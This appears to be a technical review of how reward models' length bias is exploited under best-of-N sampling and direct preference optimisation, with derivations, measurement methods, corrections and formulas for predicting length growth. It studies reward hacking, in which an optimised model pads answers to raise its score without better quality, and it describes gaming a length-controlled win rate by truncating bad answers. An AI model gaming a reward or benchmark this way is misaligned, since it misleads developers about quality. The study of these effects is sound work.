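# Length exploitation of reward models under best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimisation

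## Reward models, best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimisation

A reward model is a language model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another AI system has marked the better one. They use its scores to steer a second language model towards the kind of answer people prefer. This practice is generally called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although two popular versions of it need no reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling (BoN), a system draws N answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer trains the language model itself on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a reward model can supply the preference labels.

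Reward models tend to score longer answers higher even when quality is the same, which is known as length bias. This bias lengthens output under both best-of-N sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO), but by different amounts. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the open model Qwen2.5-7B, using the same reward model with no correction for length bias. Answers averaged 148 tokens (word fragments) under best-of-8 sampling and 254 under DPO. On the larger Gemma2-9B, the averages were 179 and 267.

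The same length bias lengthens outputs by different amounts under best-of-N sampling and DPO. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since eight samples and one particular DPO run don't necessarily apply the same optimisation pressure. The rest must come from how the two methods work.

### The Bradley–Terry reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a judge prefers one of them:

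P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

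loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Developers often build a reward model by taking a model already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and adding a final layer that outputs one number, the score. The training loss on a pair of answers is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if the rejected answer does.

This loss does not separate quality from length. A reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers higher if the preferred answer is usually the longer one, as it was in 58% of the pairs on which Zhao and colleagues tested their reward models.

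### Best-of-N sampling

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) formally defines best-of-N (BoN) sampling as drawing answers y₁ to y_N independently from the reference policy π_ref and returning the one with the largest reward r(x, y). In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The reference policy is the language model before optimisation, usually the SFT model. BoN leaves this model unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Its output is always one of the N draws from the reference policy, so it can never be longer than the longest of them.

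Beirami and colleagues also derive the probability that BoN returns a particular answer y, assuming that no two answers tie:

π_N(y|x) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

F(y) is the chance that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The answer y wins only if all N draws score at or below it and at least one of them is y. The formula uses the scores only to rank the answers.

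A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

- A has 100 tokens, reference probability 0.5 and a score of 1.0.
- B has 150 tokens, reference probability 0.3 and a score of 1.5.
- C has 250 tokens, reference probability 0.2 and a score of 3.0.

With N = 4, BoN returns C unless all four draws miss it, so C's probability increases from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The average length rises from 145 to 206 tokens. If C is no better than A, all of that growth is length exploitation, meaning longer output that raises the score without a matching gain in quality.

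The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far optimisation has moved a model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers from the optimised policy π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and identical distributions give zero. In the toy case BoN moves the distribution by 0.56 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that log N − (N − 1)/N, long quoted as the exact value for BoN, is only an upper bound. The bound is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.20 for N = 8.

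### From the KL-regularised objective to DPO

Training methods usually start from an explicit trade-off. They look for the policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over answers from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The setting β is the price of moving away from the reference policy, so a smaller β allows more movement. The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

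The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, and Z(x) rescales the results so they sum to one. In the toy case with β = 1, C's probability rises to 60% and the average length to 200 tokens, close to the result of best-of-4.

A variant of BoN analysed in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains the resemblance. It picks among the n draws at random, with weights that rise exponentially with the score. As n grows, its output distribution converges to the solution above. As the temperature of the random choice falls to zero, the variant becomes plain BoN.

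DPO reaches the same solution by a detour through algebra, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss contains only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

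DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here π_θ is the model being trained, with parameters θ. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of answer y, and it replaces the score in the reward model's loss. Each training step pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly.

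Under the formula, the preferred answer's implicit reward leads by one point when its log-ratio exceeds the other answer's by 2 nats if β is 0.5, or by 10 nats if β is 0.1. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained with a smaller β wrote longer answers on average.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) originally used recorded preferences directly, without a separate reward model. To add one, Zhao and colleagues scored both answers in each of 8,000 existing pairs and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, leaving the answers unchanged. After training, however, the model writes new answers, and their length is not limited by a pool of samples as it is in best-of-N sampling. Park and colleagues found that DPO outputs were about twice as long on average as the answers in the preference data.

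### What each method uses from the scores

BoN uses only one fact about the scores, namely which answer comes top. DPO with reward-model labels uses only which answer in a pair scores higher, and a lead of 0.01 produces the same label as a lead of 10. (A developer could instead draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The size of the lead would then show up in how often each answer won.)

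Two reinforcement learning methods also use the size of the scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) maximises the score minus a KL penalty, so a larger lead in score can offset the penalty for moving further from the reference policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to one prompt and computes each answer's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Part I* (2025) describes the effect as emphasising differences among answers to the same prompt.

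The toy answers show the difference. The table takes a group that contains A, B and C once each, and changes only the scores.

| Scores of A, B, C | BoN returns | DPO labels | GRPO advantages of A, B, C | Average length at the KL-regularised solution, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.5, 3.0 | C | C over B, C over A, B over A | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 | 200 tokens |
| 6.0, 6.5, 8.0 (5 added to each) | C | C over B, C over A, B over A | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 | 200 tokens |
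| 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 (C lowered) | C | C over B, C over A, B over A | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | 169 tokens |

Adding five points to every answer's score changes nothing in BoN or DPO, because C still comes top and every pair keeps its order. GRPO subtracts the five points along with the mean. In the KL-regularised solution, the five points become a factor in every term and in Z(x), so they cancel; Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any constant that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could therefore score every answer to an essay prompt above every answer to a factual question without lengthening the output of BoN or DPO. Its effect on length depends on whether it scores longer answers *to the same prompt* higher.

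Lowering C to 2.0 shortens the KL-regularised solution by 31 tokens on average and stops GRPO from pushing B down. BoN and the DPO labels do not change, as with any correction that shrinks a long answer's lead without overturning it.

Theory and experiment support the distinction. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward function only needs to rank answers correctly for optimisation by sampling. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal for BoN, but can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if its scores are close together.

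They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but they had squeezed its scores close together. Under RLOO, a relative of GRPO, it improved the model's true reward much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the model's own answers correctly. The experiment measured training speed, not length, but by the same logic, the size of the gap between the scores of long and short answers should affect PPO but not BoN.

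### Win rates and how to control them for length

Longer output is a fault only if quality does not rise with it, so experiments also need to measure quality, usually with a win rate. A strong language model acts as judge, choosing between the optimised model's answer and a baseline answer to the same prompt. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the judge (a version of GPT-4) gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of that probability over 805 instructions.

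Language models used as judges also have a length bias. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that GPT-4, under a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by asking the benchmark's baseline model to be concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose.

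Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(model m beats baseline b on instruction x) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

The term θ_m − θ_b is the difference in overall strength. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is a fitted weight. Because tanh flattens out for large values, the length term is only slightly larger for a very long answer than for a long one. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently.

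Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by fitting the regression, setting the length term to zero, and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, and the evaluated model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The regression then predicts a 65% chance that the evaluated model wins, which falls to 50% when the length term is set to zero.

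A developer could game the length-controlled win rate by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the controlled win rate reached 25.9%, compared with an uncontrolled rate of 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ, which guards against this, reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncontrolled rate.

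The method does well on ordinary outputs. The baseline model's range between concise and verbose prompts narrowed to 41.9%–51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Zhao and colleagues report raw and length-controlled win rates against the SFT model's answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, length control lowered the win rate from 73.8% to 68.3% for BoN and from 61.7% to 58.6% for DPO. The DPO answers were over 70% longer, yet their win rate fell by less. The regression fits a separate φ for each model and flattens large differences in length, so the size of the drop does not reliably indicate how much longer the answers became. A fair comparison also requires the lengths themselves.

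## Measuring how strongly a reward model favours length

The bias starts in the preference data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answers had more words on average in each of four widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Who chose the better answer | Preferred (words) | Rejected (words) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
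| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixture | 167 | 140 | 19% |

The gap is smallest in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 rated those answers separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, instead of giving one overall preference.

Averages like these don't prove that anyone chose an answer for its length. The AlpacaEval pairs compare 258 models with the same GPT-4 baseline. If the better models also write more, the preferred answers will be longer even when the judge ignores length. But a reward model trained on the pairs can learn this pattern whether or not length influenced the judge.

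### Length as the only reward

In an early experiment, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models with a rule that always picks the longer answer. It used three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, labelled by people), Stack (technical questions, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). The length rule matched the recorded preference in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Reward models built on Llama-7B matched it in 61.5%, 70% and 80%, so on WebGPT the trained model beat the length rule by only 5.8 percentage points.

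They then removed the reward model altogether and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on the number of tokens:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

The length-only reward peaks at 1 when the answer is exactly L tokens long, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Policies trained with this reward won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons against the SFT model's answers, while policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

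The judges in this experiment were language models, which may also favour length, but such a bias can't fully explain the results. Returning the longest of eight SFT samples won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from length-only PPO. Removing the KL penalty from length-only PPO also made answers longer on these two datasets, but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to write more descriptive text to reach the target.

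Much of the reward gained through ordinary PPO came from longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after PPO, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They used 7-billion-parameter reward models from 2023, and newer reward models show much weaker length preferences on some measures.

### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

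The simplest measurement pools answers to many prompts and correlates their scores with their lengths. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports this correlation for five reward models on the RewardBench2 benchmark. It was 0.61 for a DeBERTa-based model that OpenAssistant released in 2023, and between 0.27 and 0.47 for four newer models, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

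A pooled figure mixes two things. Writing r for the score, ℓ for the length and x for the prompt, the covariance behind the correlation splits exactly:

Cov(r, ℓ) = average over prompts of Cov(r, ℓ | x) + Cov(mean score for x, mean length for x)

The first term measures whether longer answers to the same prompt score higher, and the second measures whether prompts that get longer answers also get higher scores. The two terms can have opposite signs and cancel each other out.

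Suppose a language model gives three answers of 40, 100 and 160 tokens to a factual question, and three of 200, 260 and 320 tokens to a request for an explanation. The table shows three ways a reward model might score the six answers.

| Scores, factual question (40, 100, 160 tokens) | Scores, explanation (200, 260, 320 tokens) | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Lengths of the top-scoring answers |
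|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 160 and 320 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.99 | 1 | 160 and 320 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 8, 7, 6 | 0.59 | −1 | 40 and 200 |

In the first row, the within-prompt term is +40 and the between-prompt term is −40, so the pooled correlation is zero. Best-of-N sampling over these candidates still returns the longest answer to each prompt, 60 tokens above the average. If the reward model labels DPO pairs, it labels the longer answer as preferred in all six. A developer who checked only the pooled correlation would wrongly conclude that the reward model is unbiased.

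In the second row, every explanation gets five extra points. As before, adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt doesn't affect BoN or DPO, but the pooled correlation jumps to 0.99. In the third row, the pooled correlation is still clearly positive, but both methods now favour the shortest answers.

The within-prompt correlation is the better predictor because BoN and DPO never compare answers to different prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that preference data don't determine the between-prompt term, so two reward models can fit the data equally well but differ on a pooled measure. A correction can therefore pass the pooled test but fail the within-prompt one, as Lamparth and colleagues observed with a published method.

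To measure the within-prompt correlation, a developer samples several answers to each prompt, correlates score with length within each set and averages the results. With eight answers per prompt, Singhal and colleagues found average correlations of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, and PPO lengthened the output on all three. They also trained a reward model for harmlessness, which had a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO with that model didn't lengthen answers. The sign of the correlation therefore predicted whether PPO would lengthen answers in all four cases, although four reward models are a small sample and PPO is a different method from BoN or DPO.

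The newer reward models look very different on this measure. Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval prompts, the DeBERTa model had a within-prompt correlation of 0.17, the Skywork models had 0.07 to 0.13, and the AllenAI model had −0.06. The AllenAI model's pooled correlation on RewardBench2 was 0.37, so anyone using it to predict the within-prompt correlation would have got the sign wrong. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because the benchmarks contain different prompts and answers.

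The correlation also depends on which model wrote the answers, so they should come from the reference policy for BoN and from the training pairs for DPO. A correlation summarises the relationship as a straight line, although the real one can be curved. Its main limitation is that it can't separate length from quality. If the longer answers in a set are also more accurate, even a perfect reward model will show a positive correlation.

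### Accuracy split by length

To account for quality, a developer needs pairs in which the better answer has already been identified. The developer can split these pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter, then compute the reward model's accuracy on each group. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) did this on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*.

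| Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| INF | 96.7% | 95.7% |

FsfairX makes over four times as many mistakes when the better answer is the shorter one. If a developer uses it to label pairs for DPO, each mistake becomes a wrong training label. At these accuracies, if the better answer were longer in exactly half of the pairs, FsfairX would mark the longer answer as preferred in 59% of all pairs.

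GRM has almost no gap, but that doesn't clear it. The two groups contain different prompts, and one group may simply be harder than the other, which could create a gap or hide one. GRM did much worse on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers, including their length. Its accuracy was 87% when the better answer had the more elaborate style and 46% when the worse one did. Even INF, a model with 70 billion parameters, dropped from 93% to 52%. Formatting contributes to those drops as well as length, so they don't measure length bias alone. They do show that a balanced result on one set of pairs may not carry over to another. (Corrections often raise accuracy on one side of the split and lower it on the other.)

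### Same content, different length

The most direct test is to change only an answer's length and check whether the score changes, but it is difficult to change length alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to change a single attribute and found that it also tidied up other things.

In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the difference between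 the two versions with clean spelling is zero, as it should be.

Their estimator, RATE, averages this difference between first and second rewrites over many answers. To test it on length, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since length should have little effect on whether a review counts as positive. They then selected film reviews so that positive reviews were increasingly likely to be long. A plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing "effect" of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

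On real reward models, including FsfairX, RATE gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. That goes too far, because their proof assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on its direction. This assumption is plausible for typos but least secure for length, since a model that lengthens an answer has to add some content and one that shortens it has to cut some.

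The second reason is that BoN can return longer answers even when the reward model does not reward length itself. This would happen if, for example, the model rewarded tidy formatting and the longer samples happened to be tidier. RATE would correctly estimate that length had no effect on the score, but the within-prompt correlation would still predict the growth in length, whatever its cause. Controlled rewrites help to establish whether the reward model is responding to length itself, and a separate check of quality is needed to show that the growth is exploitation.

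### Correct but verbose answers in maths

Quality is easier to check in maths problems, because the final answer is either right or wrong. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then instructed the same model to rewrite each correct solution "in a much more verbose way", at two to three times the length, by explaining each step thoroughly and adding context while keeping the same answer. The verbose solutions averaged 477 words.

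A reward model passes if it scores the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. All five failed. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the correct solution scored higher, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
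| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias towards long answers. It couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it scored the correct one higher 84% of the time when that solution was far longer. The other four models favoured shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B did worst, with its accuracy falling 25 points when the correct solution became verbose. The developers of these models had curated their training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this curation introduced a bias towards short ones.

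This test used a single rewrite, so the objection from RATE applies. The verbose versions may differ in clarity or tone as well as length. A reader might reasonably dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, but scoring a wrong solution above it is harder to defend.

The correction works inside the reward model. Just before the final layer produces a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a vector h. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average over concise correct ones and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p, known as a linear probe, which tracks verbosity. They then removed that direction from every vector before scoring:

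h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction needs no retraining, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy for AllenAI-Llama-8B and the two Skywork-Qwen models. For Skywork-Llama-8B the improvement was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa's gap closed because its accuracy on verbose solutions, which had depended on length, fell to 47%, no better than chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

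The pooled correlation would have been a confusing measure of this correction's effect. It fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though that model's accuracy on verbose solutions had improved by 19 points.

Fein and colleagues also tested the correction under BoN, with 64 sampled solutions to each GSM8K problem and probes fitted on separate problems. DeBERTa's within-prompt correlation fell from 0.30 to almost zero, and the accuracy of its selected solutions rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the other four models, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points, because their within-prompt correlations on these samples were already within 0.03 of zero before the correction. The low scores these models gave 477-word solutions made little difference among ordinary samples.

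### When longer answers deserve higher scores

Some preference for length is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more useful information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides an answer's quality into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

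They tested the distinction with GPT-4 as the judge, comparing modified answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, and concise answers lost to them. Copying an answer three times over made it much longer without adding information, and these copies lost, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4 was therefore not simply rewarding word count. Although GPT-4 may favour detail more than people do, the argument also applies to reward models, because one that ignored the extra information in a fuller answer would be a worse guide to quality.

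A within-prompt correlation of zero is therefore the wrong target for many prompts. If the longer samples for a prompt are better, an accurate reward model should show a positive correlation, and a correction that forces it to zero will penalise good answers for being thorough. The right value can also be negative. Singhal and colleagues considered the −0.3 for their harmlessness model unsurprising, since a short refusal is often harmless.

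A better target is the correlation between length and true quality on the same answers. In maths, a developer can calculate this by checking which solutions are correct. For open-ended questions, a person or language model has to judge quality first, and either may be biased towards longer answers.

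## Predicting length growth under best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling (BoN) can lengthen output only by selecting longer samples, so its average output length can't exceed the average length of the longest of the N samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that BoN makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The same limit applies to any group of answers, so if 1% of the reference policy's answers run past 500 tokens, at most 8% of best-of-8 answers do.

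Best-of-N sampling changes an answer's probability by a factor that depends on how the answer ranks by score. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) treat scores as continuous and give this factor as N · Q^(N−1), where Q is the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. With N = 8, the top answer becomes eight times as likely and the median answer a sixteenth as likely. An answer that outscores three quarters of the others keeps roughly its original probability. Best-of-8 therefore mostly returns answers from the top quarter by score, and it lengthens output if those answers are longer than the rest.

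### The expected-maximum formula

A developer can estimate the growth from N and two measurements on sampled answers: the within-prompt correlation ρ between score and length, and the standard deviation σ of the lengths of answers to the same prompt. The derivation assumes that score and length are jointly normal for each prompt. Let z be an answer's score, measured in standard deviations above the prompt's average. The answer's length is then

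ℓ = μ + ρσz + ε

where μ is the average length and ε is the part of the length that is unrelated to the score. BoN picks the answer with the highest z, so ε still averages zero among the winners. The winner's z averages e_N, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This gives

expected rise in length = ρ · σ · e_N

If answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 80, and the correlation between score and length is 0.3, each unit of e_N adds 24 tokens. The last column of the table gives the maximum, which BoN would reach only if score and length were perfectly correlated.

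| N | e_N | Extra tokens, correlation 0.3 | Extra tokens, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 14 | 45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 25 | 82 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 34 | 114 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 42 | 141 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 50 | 166 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 56 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 78 | 259 |

Length growth slows quickly as N increases. The first doubling of N adds 14 tokens, and the doubling from 32 to 64 adds fewer than 7. The predicted rise is only about 100 tokens even with 60,000 samples per prompt, the number Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

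Length grows slowly with N because e_N never exceeds √(2 log N). *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds a similar rate by approximating BoN, under strong assumptions, with the KL-regularised solution, using a β that depends on N and a strength that grows roughly as √(2 log N). Extra samples also bring diminishing returns in reward, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, although each one takes as much compute to generate as the last.

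Predicted length growth depends more on the correlation between reward and length than on N. With the same spread of lengths, the correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT in 2023 implies 82 extra tokens at N = 8. Lamparth and colleagues list lower correlations for AlpacaEval prompts. At N = 64, their 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B implies 25 extra tokens, and their −0.06 for the AllenAI model implies 11 fewer.

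### Where the estimate fails

If every sampled answer to a factual question is about eight tokens long, BoN can't pick a much longer one. The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so a developer should calculate ρσ for each prompt and average the results. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 throughout, but σ is 80 tokens on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half. Best-of-8 then adds about 34 tokens on the first half and 2 on the second, an average of 18.

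Calculating σ from all answers pooled is a worse mistake. In the earlier example of a factual question and a request for an explanation, the pooled standard deviation is 94 tokens, but within each prompt it is 49. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the samples more alike and usually reduces σ.

Answer lengths often have a long right tail, but mild skew changes the estimate only slightly. If the logarithm of length is normal, with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation as before, the rise is 36 tokens at N = 8 and 63 at N = 64, compared with 34 and 56 in the table.

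Rare, very long answers cause larger errors in the formula. Suppose 95% of answers have 200 tokens, 5% have 600, and the reward model always scores the long ones highest. With normally distributed scores, ρσ is about 41 tokens, so the formula predicts 59 extra tokens at N = 8 and 97 at N = 64. The actual increases are 115 and 365 tokens. The increase at N = 64 is so large because 64 samples include at least one long answer 96% of the time.

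**Token limits.** A cap on answer length reduces growth. In the worked example, a 300-token cap would lower the rise at N = 64 from 56 tokens to 47, assuming that cutting answers off didn't change their scores. But a reward model may well penalise an answer that stops mid-sentence, which would lower the rise further.

Some reward models score longer answers higher only up to a certain length. With a large N, most of the top candidates are past that length and the choice among them depends on other features, so the formula overestimates length growth. If the reward falls for very long answers, the selected answers can get shorter as N increases.

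### Checking the estimate on a stored pool

A developer can avoid these assumptions by measuring the length growth directly. One stored pool of, say, 64 answers per prompt, with a score and a length for each, is enough to measure it for every N up to 64. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) used this approach to evaluate quality, collecting 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each AlpacaEval prompt and selecting the best of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

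Picking one subset for each N wastes most of the pool. Gao and colleagues instead used an unbiased estimator that makes use of all the stored answers. If a developer ranks M stored answers from the lowest score to the highest, the answer at rank i wins in this share of all possible subsets of size N:

w_i = C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gao and colleagues applied the estimator to reward scores, but the same weights work for length. The expected length of the selected answer is the sum over all ranks i of w_i times the length of the answer at rank i.

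Suppose four stored answers have 150, 240, 180 and 230 tokens, in order of rising score. At N = 1, every answer has the same weight, and the average length is 200 tokens. At N = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives an average of 215 tokens. At N = 4, the highest-scoring answer is always selected, so the average is 230 tokens.

The estimate gets noisier as N approaches the size of the pool, because it depends on fewer answers per prompt. The right baseline for length growth is the average length of the stored samples. *Sentence-level Reward Model* instead compared its selections with greedy decoding, in which the language model always takes the most likely next token, and greedy answers may differ in length from sampled ones.

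Plotting the selected length against e_N is a simple way to test the formula. If it holds, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the average ρσ. An upward bend suggests rare long answers that score highly, and a downward bend suggests a token limit or a flattening reward curve.

### Measured length as N grows

Very few studies report the length of selected answers at more than one N. Research on reward hacking at inference time, including most work from 2025 and 2026, tracks quality instead. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary BoN on GSM8K maths problems first rises and then falls as N increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Raising N past this threshold distorts the output further without improving the true reward. The paper's analysis also allows other patterns, including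 steady improvement and immediate decline.

If length and reward are positively correlated, the length predicted by the formula keeps rising with N even after quality has peaked. Any growth in length beyond that point is therefore exploitation.

*RRM* (2024) provides a rare direct measurement. It applied BoN to answers from Gemma-2-9b-it on AlpacaEval prompts, using a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. In around 60% of those pairs the preferred answer was the longer one. The selected answers averaged 3,072 characters at N = 8 and 2,992 at N = 64. (With a corrected reward model, the average was 1,770 at both.)

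The formula predicts that length growth relative to a single sample should be about 65% larger at N = 64 than at N = 8. If the first eight samples had added 500 characters, the other 56 should have added over 300 more. Instead, average length fell by 80 characters. A flattening reward curve or a token limit could explain this, but two values of N aren't enough to tell which. According to the judge, quality still improved, with the raw win rate against GPT-4 rising from 50.1% to 57.6% and the length-controlled win rate from 36.9% to 40.5%.

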